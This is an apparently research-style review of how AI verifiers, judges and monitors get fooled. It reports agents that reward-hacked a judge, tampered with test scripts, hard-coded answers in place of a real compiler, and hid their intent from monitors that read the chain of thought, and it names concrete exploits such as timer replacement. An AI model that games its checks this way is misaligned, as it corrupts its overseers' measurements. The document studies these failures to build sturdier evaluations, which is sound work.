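| GCG | Adds text chosen with the target's gradients | None |
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request | Classed as none, although a judge's feedback normally guides the rewriting |
| Best-of-N | Makes random changes to the spelling and collects up to 10,000 replies | Picks the most harmful-looking reply |
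| GCG-REINFORCE | Extends GCG | Its scores steer the search |

The researchers attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time, three of four other judges were right 51% to 59% of the time.

Tuning an attack to a judge made JailJudge, one of the four judges, worse at telling harmful replies from harmless ones when the replies came from Llama 3.1 8B. Given a random harmful reply and a random harmless one, it scored the harmful one higher 64% of the time for replies produced by GCG, but only 48% of the time for GCG-REINFORCE, which is no better than chance. Human ratings of harmfulness also didn't rise as the attacks went on, so further optimisation wasn't producing more harmful content.

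These error rates describe difficult cases, because StrongREJECT's screening had already removed the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. Accuracy across all replies would be higher, but a tester counting successes relies on the judge for the flagged replies.

To correct an ASR, the researchers multiply it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. If the measured ASR is 80% and a quarter of the flagged replies are harmful, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction is rough because it treats a request with one flagged reply the same as a request with fifty. A request with more flagged replies is more likely to have at least one that is harmful, so the researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request.

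Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the high success rates in their retest. Checking only the successes can lower a measured rate but not raise it, because it can't recover harmful replies that an automatic scorer missed.

### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

A model can also learn to fool a judge during training, without anyone designing an attack. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Meta. Gaia2 is a set of tasks in a simulated smartphone, where agents send messages, manage calendars and order taxis. If an action changes something, the verifier compares that action with a reference solution. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a judge model to check whether free text, such as the body of a message, means the same as the reference.

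The researchers used the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the search tasks, only the agent's final message to the user counts, so the result depended almost entirely on the judge. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code fragments, which the judge accepted even though they contained no real answer. The agent didn't need the judge's weights or prompt, because it could learn from the reward alone which messages worked.

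Froger and colleagues added a check on the message's style to every task. In follow-up experiments, the check stopped this exploit and they saw no further reward hacking. But it also relies on a judge model, so a model trained for longer might learn to get past it.

In a set of 450 attempts that people had labelled by hand, 99% of those the verifier passed were correct, compared with 53% of those passed by a judge model that had to assess everything by itself. Exact checks evidently leave a judge much less room for error. But the attempts came from running various models on the tasks, so they provide little evidence about how the verifier would handle agents trained to exploit it.

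### Held-out judges, panels and human labels

One remedy is to score the final results with a judge held out from both the attack and the training. It should catch many exploits tuned to another judge, since BITE's answers transferred poorly to other judges. It will miss exploits that rely on weaknesses the judges share, such as the preference for long answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* measures how much judges' errors overlap. The three judges that were 51% to 59% accurate overall were only 17% to 30% accurate on replies that all the other judges had misjudged. If the judges erred independently, their accuracy would not have dropped on those replies. A held-out judge can therefore confirm another judge's mistake.

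Panels of judges face the same problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judges' average scores did not clearly match human ratings, and that on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. But Maloyan and Namiot found that a panel of seven different models reduced the success rate of hidden instructions to between 10% and 19%. The two results are compatible because an instruction that hijacks one model may not work on the other six, while a borderline reply can mislead them all in the same way. An attacker who knows the whole panel could also optimise against its combined score, as attackers have done with an image classifier and its detector.

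Human labels are the only remedy here that doesn't rely on another model, but they cost too much to apply to every reply. Labellers also need a definition of a successful attack. Those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A tester who counted only replies that posed a practical danger would find fewer successes.

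The labels also covered only flagged replies, so they show how many reported successes were false but not how many real ones the judge missed. With labels for a random sample of unflagged replies, a tester could estimate the share of all replies that are harmful:

share flagged × precision + share not flagged × miss rate,

where the miss rate is the share of unflagged replies that are really harmful. Suppose a judge flags 20% of replies, 60% of those are harmful, and 5% of the rest are harmful too. The flagged replies contribute 12 percentage points and the unflagged ones 4, for a total of 16%. A tester who labelled only the flagged replies would report 12% and miss a quarter of the harmful output.

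## Can a weaker attacker with source access prepare a verifier for stronger ones?

Developers have to finish a verifier before the models it will grade exist, so they can only test it against attackers weaker than the ones it will face. But they can give those attackers the verifier's source code, which a model under evaluation normally lacks. In two sets of experiments published in 2026, weaker models with source access made verifiers much harder for stronger models to cheat without seeing the code. The stronger models were far better at cheating when they could read the code too.

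### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues automated hardening with three AI agents. The hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, and the fixer patches it. The solver does the task honestly to check that the patched verifier still accepts real work. Before the loop starts, the solver gets up to four tries at the original task, and the researchers drop any task it doesn't solve.

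Each round then has three steps:

1. The hacker attacks up to three times. After a failure it can read a summary of what it tried and how the verifier responded. If all three attempts fail, the loop ends and the task counts as robust against this attacker.
2. The fixer studies the successful exploit and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. It can also rule that the "exploit" was really an honest solution and leave the verifier alone.
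3. The solver attempts the task once against the patched verifier. If it passes, the patch becomes permanent. If it fails, the loop discards the patch, and the fixer tries again in the next round with a record of the failure.

The loop allows ten such rounds. One round is rarely enough, because many tasks have several independent weaknesses and patching one leaves the others open.

The hacker can read the verifier's source code but can't change it. By default it loses this access after the eighth round, so any remaining rounds are blind. Zhong and colleagues use these blind rounds to confirm that the verifier resists the kind of attacker it will face in practice. This check is weak because the attacker is still the weaker model, and it is skipped if the loop ends before the blind rounds.

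The loop also has a shared pool of patches. Tasks in a benchmark often use the same grading code, so their fixers would otherwise keep writing the same patch. A fixer that finds a general remedy, such as a check for timer tampering, adds it to the pool. Fixers working on other tasks then use a round to copy it into their own verifiers instead of responding to a new attack. No task can have two of these copying rounds in a row, so every task keeps producing its own exploits.

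On KernelBench, the pool gathered 171 contributions from 45 tasks over 14 rounds, including the rounds spent copying. The final verifier for task 001 used 15 of those contributions, all from 13 other tasks.

### How information could replace capability

The hypothesis behind the loop is that information can make up for a gap in capability. A weak model may recognise a flaw in the code that only a stronger model would guess without seeing it. If the patch removes the flaw itself, stronger attackers can't exploit it either, however they search.

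Suppose a verifier has 20 flaws. A strong blind attacker would find 8 of them, a weak blind attacker 4, and a weak attacker with the source code 12. If those 12 include all 8, and every patch works and adds no new flaw, patching the 12 brings the strong blind attacker's success rate to zero. But a strong attacker with the source code might find 18 flaws, including the same 12, and would still have 6 to use.

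The protection therefore depends on how much the two lists of flaws overlap. If the weak model overlooks even one of the 8 while reading the code, the strong model can still exploit it. Zhong and colleagues accept that the loop can patch only what its hacker finds. They expect the overlap to be greatest between models of the same generation, which have learned from similar data, and suggest replacing the hacker from time to time. That is a good reason to run the loop alongside the training of a similar model, and to expect less from a hacker that is several generations old.

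### Results on KernelBench

Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer on KernelBench. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, served as held-out evaluators and attacked the verifier without seeing it. Gemini made 49 attempts without hints and 133 that each followed one of 15 publicly reported exploits. An attack succeeded if the verifier reported a speed-up of at least 12 times.

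Hardening reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate (ASR) from 76% to 0% without hints and from 62% to 0% with published exploits. Opus 4.7's rate without hints fell from 61% to 0%. Opus comes from a different company, so the hardening did not work only against Gemini models.

Zhong and colleagues also ran the loop with a blind hacker, without the pool, and with neither advantage.

| In-loop hacker | Shared pool | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro, published exploits | Opus 4.7, no hints | Opus 4.7, published exploits |
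|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | – | 76% | 62% | 61% | 44% |
| Blind | No | 20% | 52% | 61% | 44% |
| Blind | Yes | 0% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Reads source | No | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reads source | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With neither advantage, the hacker ran out of attacks to try and the loop ended after two rounds, leaving a verifier that was no better against Opus than the original. Source access alone fixed nearly everything. This result supports the hypothesis most directly because the hacker gained only information.

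The pool alone did almost as well. A blind hacker with the pool brought Gemini's rate to 0% without hints and to 6% with published exploits. The pool works more like a larger attack budget, because exploits found on 100 tasks all improve the same grading code, and it gives the hacker no information about the verifier. On a benchmark like KernelBench, where tasks share that code, a developer could apparently get most of the benefit without source access.

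The remaining differences are small. The 6% for Gemini is about 8 attacks out of 133, and the 6% for Opus is 3 out of 49. Each row also covers only one finished verifier, and another run of the same loop might have produced different patches.

### Over-restriction

A fixer can always stop an exploit by making the verifier reject more submissions, including honest ones. On KernelBench, the verifier from the final round had an attack success rate of 0%, but it also rejected every honest submission, for a benign pass rate of 0%.

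This happened because Zhong and colleagues had replaced the AI solver with the task's reference solution to save money, and ran that solution against every patch. The reference solution never uses the standard function for compiling custom GPU code, although the task's instructions recommend it and honest solutions usually rely on it. When the fixers blocked that function along with the exploits, the reference solution still passed, so the loop didn't detect the error.

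The fault disappeared for a while in round 11, when a fixer that was copying patches from the pool tested them on its own solution, saw the solution fail and narrowed the patch. In later rounds, fixers copied the broad version back from other tasks.

After the run, the researchers showed Gemini 3 Flash the final verifier and an honest solution that the verifier had rejected, and asked for the smallest change to the verifier that would let the solution pass. They then made the same change to the verifiers from earlier rounds. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

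| Round | ASR without hints, before repair | Benign pass rate, before repair | ASR without hints, after repair | Benign pass rate, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 61% | 98% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 11 | 0% | 94% | 0% | 98% |
| 13 (final) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

In round 5, the 0% ASR was misleading because the checks that stopped cheats also stopped honest submissions. Once the repair removed those checks, Gemini's attacks succeeded 61% of the time. By round 8, the verifier had other defences, and relaxing it had no measurable downside. A tester who reports only the ASR can't distinguish these two cases.

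The benign pass rate also depends on which model writes the honest solutions. In round 11, the unrepaired verifier accepted 94% of Gemini's solutions but only 22% of Opus 4.7's. Opus tended to set up its own connection to a mathematics library, and a patch that ran every timed trial in a new thread broke that connection. Gemini usually used the standard software, which the patch did not affect. If a loop's only solver is a Gemini model, its verifier could therefore reject most of another model's honest solutions without anyone noticing.

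The repaired verifier has had less scrutiny than the one before it. Zhong and colleagues scored their existing attacks against it but did not report a new search for exploits, so they might have missed a gap that the repair opened.

### Results on Terminal Bench

The same team tried the full loop on 77 Terminal Bench tasks, this time with Gemini 3 Flash as the solver. These tasks are much more varied than KernelBench's, and hardening helped less. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 39.2% to 16.7% without hints and from 50% to 39% with published exploits. The benign pass rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%.

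These rates count every attack that passed the verifier, including some that were honest solutions. After a judge model removed those, the rate without hints fell from 31.5% to 12.7%, a similar proportional drop.

Part of the improvement could come from the verifiers being stricter overall. The hardened versions accepted about 86% as many honest attempts as the originals. If they had reduced accepted attacks by the same proportion, without getting better at detecting cheating, the ASR with published exploits would have fallen from 50% to 43%, about two-thirds of the measured drop. For attacks without hints, the same calculation explains only a quarter of the drop, so most of that improvement came from patches that distinguished cheating from honest work.

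In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a task asked for repairs to a faulty statistical program, and an attacker faked the signal that the program was working. The fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation, which blocked the fake but also rejected honest repairs that used a slightly different and equally reasonable formula.

The comparison of source access and the pool uses starting rates of 42.3% and 51.6% instead of 39.2% and 50.4%. The team ran three versions of the loop and attacked the original verifiers again each time. Because the originals were the same in all three runs, the appendix combines the results into one estimate, while the main results use a single run.

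| In-loop hacker | Shared pool | ASR, no hints | ASR, published exploits | Benign pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | – | 42.3% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| Blind | Yes | 22.3% | 56.2% | 77.0% |
| Reads source | No | 24.0% | 45.9% | 72.6% |
| Reads source | Yes | 16.9% | 39.5% | 64.8% |

The paper's main text gives 56.2% as a starting rate for published exploits, but the appendix shows that this is the rate after hardening with a blind hacker. The original verifiers had a slightly lower rate. The increase after hardening is within sampling error in the raw figures, but it is clearer after the judge model removed honest solutions, from 42.9% to 50.7%.

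Hardening can evidently make a verifier worse. Most of the published exploits replace a program that the verifier depends on. Zhong and colleagues think the blind hacker never tried this, so the fixers never defended against it. The fixers' patches also made the verifier run more commands, each of which gave these exploits another place to interfere. The hacker with source access could see what the verifier depended on.

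Even with both advantages, the loop did little to stop the published exploits. The most effective one still succeeded 73% of the time, down from 87%. Human researchers devised all eight of these exploits, and the loop did better against attacks that models devised themselves. The table also shows a tradeoff, because the version with the lowest attack success rates had the lowest benign pass rate.

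Some tasks have flaws that no patch to the tests can fix. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the sandbox, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the verifier can't check whether the agent overwrote the file first.

### Patching a shared environment

Wang and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they used BenchJack, their auditing system, to repair the benchmarks it had broken. A coding agent patches each benchmark against BenchJack's exploit, then BenchJack audits the patched version and tries to write a new exploit. The two alternate until BenchJack fails to write one or the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

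The first round of patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones when it was run again. The table compares its first exploit with its new one for six of the ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks cheated before patching | Tasks cheated by the new exploit |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 |
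| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 |

A tester who reran only the old exploits would have called all six benchmarks nearly secure. This again shows the weakness of a static attack set. The only change between the two tests was that the attacker could read the patches.

Most of the failures have the same cause. In FrontierSWE and SkillsBench, the agent and the verifier share a sandbox, which the agent fully controls before the verifier starts. A patch can remove suspicious files or look for a trustworthy copy of a program, but the agent can prepare for any such check. SkillsBench's patches, for example, deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the next exploit used larger ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers have to abandon this design, because patching the code can't separate the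 agent from the verifier. MLE-bench instead failed because its public files still let an agent match the test questions with answers available online.

On AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, which isolate the agent better, the first patches more than halved the share of hackable tasks. After three rounds, BenchJack could cheat on fewer than 10% of the tasks in each of the four, and on none in WebArena or OSWorld. AgentBench improved less than the others because only 33% of its tasks were hackable at the start.

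The attacker had read the latest patches when these final rates were measured, which made the test harder than the blind attacks on KernelBench. But the rates don't show whether weak attackers can prepare a verifier for strong ones, because Claude Code was both attacker and defender, and no stronger attacker tried the finished benchmarks.

The loop also lacks an honest solver, and the results don't include a benign pass rate. This matters in OSWorld, where some tasks are impossible and the agent is supposed to declare failure. An agent could earn these points by declaring failure immediately, so the fixer required at least three other actions first. BenchJack's next exploit waited three times and then declared failure, which accounts for the 29 tasks in the table. An honest agent that immediately recognized an impossible task and declared failure would now lose the point.

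### Which attackers do the KernelBench zeros cover?

The attackers who scored 0% on KernelBench were blind and got no feedback. Zhong and colleagues also collected one set of submissions and scored the same files against every version of the verifier, so the attackers never worked against the patches directly.

They defend this method by arguing, correctly, that a blind attacker without feedback would write the same submission whichever version was running. This makes the versions easy to compare, but it also means the held-out evaluators formed a static attack set. The results can't show how a strong attacker would have responded to a rejection or to seeing the new code.

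All of the scores come from task 001, a matrix multiplication. The researchers chose a single task because every task at this level of KernelBench has the same verifier. But 4 of the 15 published exploits depend on features of particular tasks, such as an output that is nearly always close to zero or a step that can be skipped. A plain matrix multiplication offers little chance to use these exploits, so the test provides little evidence about whether the verifier would catch them on other tasks.

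The 0% is also imprecise, since the true rate could still be as high as about 6% with no successes in 49 independent attempts. An exploit that produced a false 5x speed-up would also have counted as a failure, because the threshold was 12x.

Gemini 3 Flash was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds of the loop, another sign that weaknesses remained, even though the verifier had blocked every held-out attack since round 8. Having read the source code, this weaker attacker could still exploit the verifier when two stronger blind attackers could not. The experiment therefore supports a claim about stronger blind attackers, but not one about stronger attackers with the source code.

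Zhong and colleagues' threat model covers only blind attackers. They give the in-loop hacker more access than these attackers have, as a margin of safety. They also exclude developers who leak answers to their own models, since someone who controls the whole test can get around any verifier.

This is a reasonable threat model for a private benchmark that a model takes once. It fits less well when the hardened verifiers are public, as theirs are. An agent in training also receives a reward for each attempt, feedback that the held-out attackers did not have.

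### Stronger attackers who can read the source

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, ran the missing test by letting the stronger models read the hardened verifiers. Both papers report 3,632 hacks from the blind audit, but these cover 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0 in the new paper and only 13 in the earlier one. If the new count is right, blind attackers had come much closer to BenchJack's result than the earlier count implied.

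The newer method first moves the verifier into its own sandbox. A program runs the reference solution, notes which files it changes, and lists what may pass from the agent's sandbox to the verifier's. This first list is deliberately broad and usually includes the agent's whole working directory. In the hacker-fixer loop that follows, fixers can change the list as well as patch the verifier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra hardened the verifiers. The stronger GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked them, with three attempts at each task.

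| Tasks | Attacker | Blind ASR, before | Blind ASR, after | ASR with source, before | ASR with source, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% | 7.8% | 82.4% | 49.3% |
| | Opus 5 | 69.9% | 12.1% | 99.3% | 63.1% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 8.2% | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| KernelBench (53) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5% | 0.0% | 95.6% | 62.9% |
| | Opus 5 | 93.1% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 81.1% |
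| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 44.0% |
| SETA (155) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 69.0% | 20.2% | 80.6% | 66.2% |
| | Opus 5 | 90.1% | 35.1% | 98.9% | 74.2% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2% | 27.5% | 92.9% | 71.8% |

Hardening helped against every attacker at both levels of access, but the gap between the two levels is still very large. On KernelBench, Opus 5 failed in all 159 blind attempts but succeeded in 129 of 159 when it could read the source code of the same verifiers. The blind result is therefore almost no help in estimating how many flaws are left.

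Most honest solutions still passed. On Terminal Bench, the benign pass rate stayed within about two percentage points of its original level for all three models. On SETA, the collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, the rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini and from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus.

Much of the protection against blind attackers came from the separate sandbox. On KernelBench, separation alone cut the blind rates to between 0% and 3.1%. These near-zero rates are therefore evidence for keeping the agent and the verifier apart, but add little to the case for using a weak attacker with source access. The loop's effect on KernelBench appears only in attacks with the source code, where it lowered the rates by a further 11 to 34 points.

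Terminal Bench tests the hypothesis better because separation left more to fix and because Zeng and colleagues ran the loop both with and without source access for the hacker. The table shows Opus 5's success rates.

| Version | Blind | Published exploits | With source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sandbox only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Plus a loop with a blind hacker | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% |
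| Plus a loop with a hacker that reads the source | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Using a weak blind hacker to prepare the verifier added little protection beyond the separate sandbox. Giving the same model the source code further cut Opus 5's blind success rate by more than half. Unlike the KernelBench comparison, this one covers 102 tasks and involves no shared grading code that could explain the result. It is good evidence that source access made up for part of the gap in capability, although a stronger attacker that also had the source code still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts.

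Further rounds helped mainly against attackers with the source code. Between the fifth round and the fifteenth, Opus 5's success rate with the source code fell from 72.9% to 63.1%, while its blind rate fell only from 13.1% to 12.1%. A developer who tested only with blind attackers would have seen little reason to continue after the fifth round.

Attacking each new version of the verifier worked better than collecting exploits in advance. For comparison, the researchers gathered up to 15 successful attacks on each task and asked the fixer for a single repair that stopped them all. With the usual checks on honest solutions, attacks by Opus 5 with source access still succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Without those checks, the single repair lowered the rate to 72.5%, but the benign pass rate fell from 94.4% to 83.0%.

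In one task, which involved fixing the astronomy software Astropy, the tests compared numbers with a function from a standard library, and the hacker replaced that function with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, but in a later round the hacker found a way to overwrite that too, so the fixer wrote the comparisons directly into the tests. After several more exchanges, Opus 5 failed in all three attempts with access to the source code. It succeeded in all three against the single repair, which still relied on the library's function.

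The full loop puts each patch through three checks. A reviewer rejects any patch that weakens a real test or changes what the task requires. The patched verifier must accept a set of known honest solutions, and a solver must then complete the task from scratch. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three checks, Opus 5's benign pass rate on Terminal Bench ended at 71.2% instead of 91.2%. Its attack success rate with the source code was also lower, at 57.5%, so ranking by that rate alone would have favored the less usable verifiers.

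## How are evaluators kept separate from what they measure?

Zhong and colleagues kept a set of exploits and two attacking models out of the hardening of the KernelBench verifier. If the fixers had worked from those exploits, the hardened verifier's score of 0% would have shown only that the patches stop the attacks they target. To keep an evaluator separate, testers have to prevent information about it from reaching, by any route, the people, programs or models it measures.

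### What testers can hold out

| Held out | What it measures | What contaminates it |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Whether a solution works beyond the tests the agent could see | The agent finds the tests or their answers, or a developer trains the model on them |
| A corpus of known attacks | Whether a defence stops attacks that its builders didn't use | The builders, or the models that write the patches, already know the attacks |
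| An attacking model | Whether a defence stops an attacker it wasn't tuned against | The builders patch the defence against that model's attacks, or the model learns from published patches |
| A judge | Whether an apparent success is real | An attack or a training run uses the judge's scores, or those of a judge that makes the same mistakes |
| A monitoring signal | What a model is doing, judged from evidence that training didn't shape | Training rewards or punishes the signal itself |

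The KernelBench test uses published exploits as a held-out corpus. Other teams had reported them before the hardening run began, so the run's patches did not influence them. People, agents trained with reinforcement learning and models from several companies found the exploits, which cover a wider range than one model would be likely to produce.

But the exploits were public. The trick of replacing the verifier's timer with one that always returns zero, for example, had been public since 2025. Gemini 3 Flash, the model inside the loop, may have learned about such tricks in training. The exploits' 0% success rate after hardening therefore can't show whether the loop found the weaknesses independently or relied on what the model already knew. This matters little to a developer who wants to block the known exploits, but more to one who wants to know how well the loop would guard against new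 ones.

An attacking model stops being held out once someone acts on its results. If the builders read Gemini 3.1 Pro's successful attacks and patched the verifier against them, Gemini would become another in-loop hacker, and the final measurement would need a different model. Repeated testing can also make an evaluator less useful as a held-out test, even when the builders see only its scores.

### Hiding the chain of thought from graders

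Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read this text for signs of cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a model punished in training for showing an intent to misbehave in its output may still show that intent in its chain of thought, if the training doesn't directly reward or punish the chain of thought.

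If a grader reads both the chain of thought and the finished program, and lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions faking a test, the model can avoid the penalty either by not faking tests or by not mentioning that it does. If it learns to leave out the mention, a monitor that reads the chain of thought will detect less cheating even though the amount of cheating hasn't changed.

OpenAI normally hides the chain of thought from the automated graders that help set the reward, but it accidentally gave them access to it during some of the training of its recent models. It then published evidence that the mistake had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

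Rewards for the final answer might also reshape the reasoning that leads to it, even if no grader reads that reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception, and finds that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't appear to reduce it much. Models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A developer can therefore make monitoring easier by replacing a large model with a smaller one that thinks for longer and has similar abilities, but this needs more computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

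### Held-out tests that combine features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a suite of visible tests it could use to improve its program. The researchers then scored the program on a second suite the agent had never seen.

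The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. In the database task, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may ask for all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both suites. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap:

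gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many of the gaps were large. Claude Code's gap averaged roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, whichever of three search programs managed its attempts.

Gaps also grew with the size of the task, measured by the length of a reference solution. Zhao and colleagues report an increase of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size in their summary, but 27 points in their detailed analysis, where the figure applies to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. At that rate, doubling the length adds about 8 points. Gaps still varied a great deal among tasks of similar length, and the fit has an R² of only 0.21, where 1 would mean that length explained all the variation.

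Deliberate cheating was rare, but in one extreme case Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cheated on a task to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" just looked up the expected output in that table, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program chose the table over the real compiler because it selected versions by their visible scores.

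More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join. The agent hadn't tried to deceive anyone, so the gap between visible and held-out scores reflects a lack of ability as well as cheating. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures came from a lack of ability.

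Showing the agents more tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added some combined tests to the visible suite, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly moved on several other tasks. Extra tests can show an agent what is missing, but they don't help an agent that can't write a program that satisfies them all.

Another experiment shows how easily held-out tests become contaminated. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of its 299 held-out tests. But the compiler's developer had built it against a large public collection called the GCC torture suite, which was also the source of 150 of the held-out tests, so about half of them were not held out for this compiler. If it passed all 150, as seems likely, it passed only about 66% of the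 remaining 149. Most of its failures were on tests of whether it reports an error when given invalid code, which the torture suite doesn't check.

### Held-out tests drawn at random

An earlier experiment found that held-out tests added little. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could easily cheat by reading or editing the test files in their working directory. The researchers held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten.

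The researchers treated a submission as suspicious if it passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. The three agents produced 14 such submissions. The researchers examined them and found seven cases of reward hacking, three heuristic solutions and four honest mistakes. A heuristic solution uses a shortcut that works for many inputs but not all, such as always answering zero when zero is usually correct. The honest mistakes were programs that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

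Claude Code's results suggest that the held-out tests added so little because the visible tests already caught most heuristic solutions. On the 145 problems with clear and correct tests, it submitted about 30 heuristic solutions. Around 24 failed the visible tests, three passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, and three passed all the tests.

GPT-5 did better as a judge. It read each problem and the submitted code, and on the same 145 problems it wrongly flagged one submission and missed no known case of cheating. Gabor and colleagues later tested newer models with this judge alone and dropped the held-out tests. But the evidence for the judge includes only 12 confirmed cases of cheating. People reviewed the submissions that at least one automatic method had flagged and only spot-checked the others, so they could have missed cheating that no method flagged. Gabor and colleagues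 also expect cheating to be harder for judges to detect in larger programs with more complex goals.

### How both results can be true

EvilGenie's held-out tests come from the same source as its visible ones, so they tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose a heuristic solution gives a wrong answer on 2% of the inputs that a test author tends to write. The chance that at least one of ten more such tests exposes it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the ten held-out tests instead check for a new kind of mistake by combining features in ways that the solution handles correctly only half the time, and the failures are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%.

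Randomly chosen held-out tests are still useful against memorisation. On EvilGenie's 145 clear problems, no program that relied on stored answers to the visible tests passed all the held-out tests.

The two experiments also treated honest programs that failed held-out tests differently. Gabor and colleagues counted them as false alarms because they wanted to identify reward hacking, while in SpecBench these failures increase the gap. A contest problem also needs only one short program, whereas SpecBench's reference solutions run from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines, so their features have far more opportunities to conflict.

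A developer who sets aside some existing tests at random can expect to catch a program that has memorised answers, but probably not one that shares the test authors' assumptions. Catching the second kind takes new tests of behaviour that the specification requires but the visible tests don't cover.

### Secrecy, isolation and unpredictability

Testers can separate an agent from its evaluator by keeping the checks secret, by blocking the agent's access to the grader, or by publishing the method and choosing the particular test at random.

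| Means | What the agent lacks | What it doesn't prevent | Remedy after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Knowledge of the checks | Lucky or educated guesses | Write new checks |
| Isolation | A way to alter the grader or reach the answers | Submissions that exploit a missing check | Close the route and run the test again |
| Unpredictability | The seed or the particular test | Cheats that work on every version of the test | Draw a new seed |

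Zeng and colleagues isolated the verifier in their hardening loop but didn't keep it secret. The hacker had read-only access to the verifier's code, a description of how it ran and a list of the outputs it would examine, so it could look for missing checks but couldn't replace a test.

In EvilGenie, by contrast, the held-out tests were secret, but models could edit the visible tests and the script that ran them. In one case, Gemini changed the script, although the program it submitted was correct.

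Random checks can protect a verifier even when its source code is public. Suppose the earlier verifier replaces its three fixed checks with 3 of the 20 properties, drawn at random after each submission arrives. An attacker who can fake only 3 properties then has a 1 in 1,140 chance of passing per attempt, even after reading the code. Over a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one pass is about 8.4%. Earlier failures don't reveal which properties will be checked next, because every draw is new.

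Three randomly selected checks are less thorough than all 20. An honest submission that lacks one of the 20 properties still passes 85% of the time. The selection also affects comparisons between agents, so a tester should give every agent the same checks or average over many draws.

### Testing an answer on a renamed problem

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about trains to test whether models find general rules. Each puzzle describes some trains, labels them eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels. In a simple example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can cheat by answering "train0 goes east". A verifier that checks only whether the answer labels the listed trains correctly will accept both answers.

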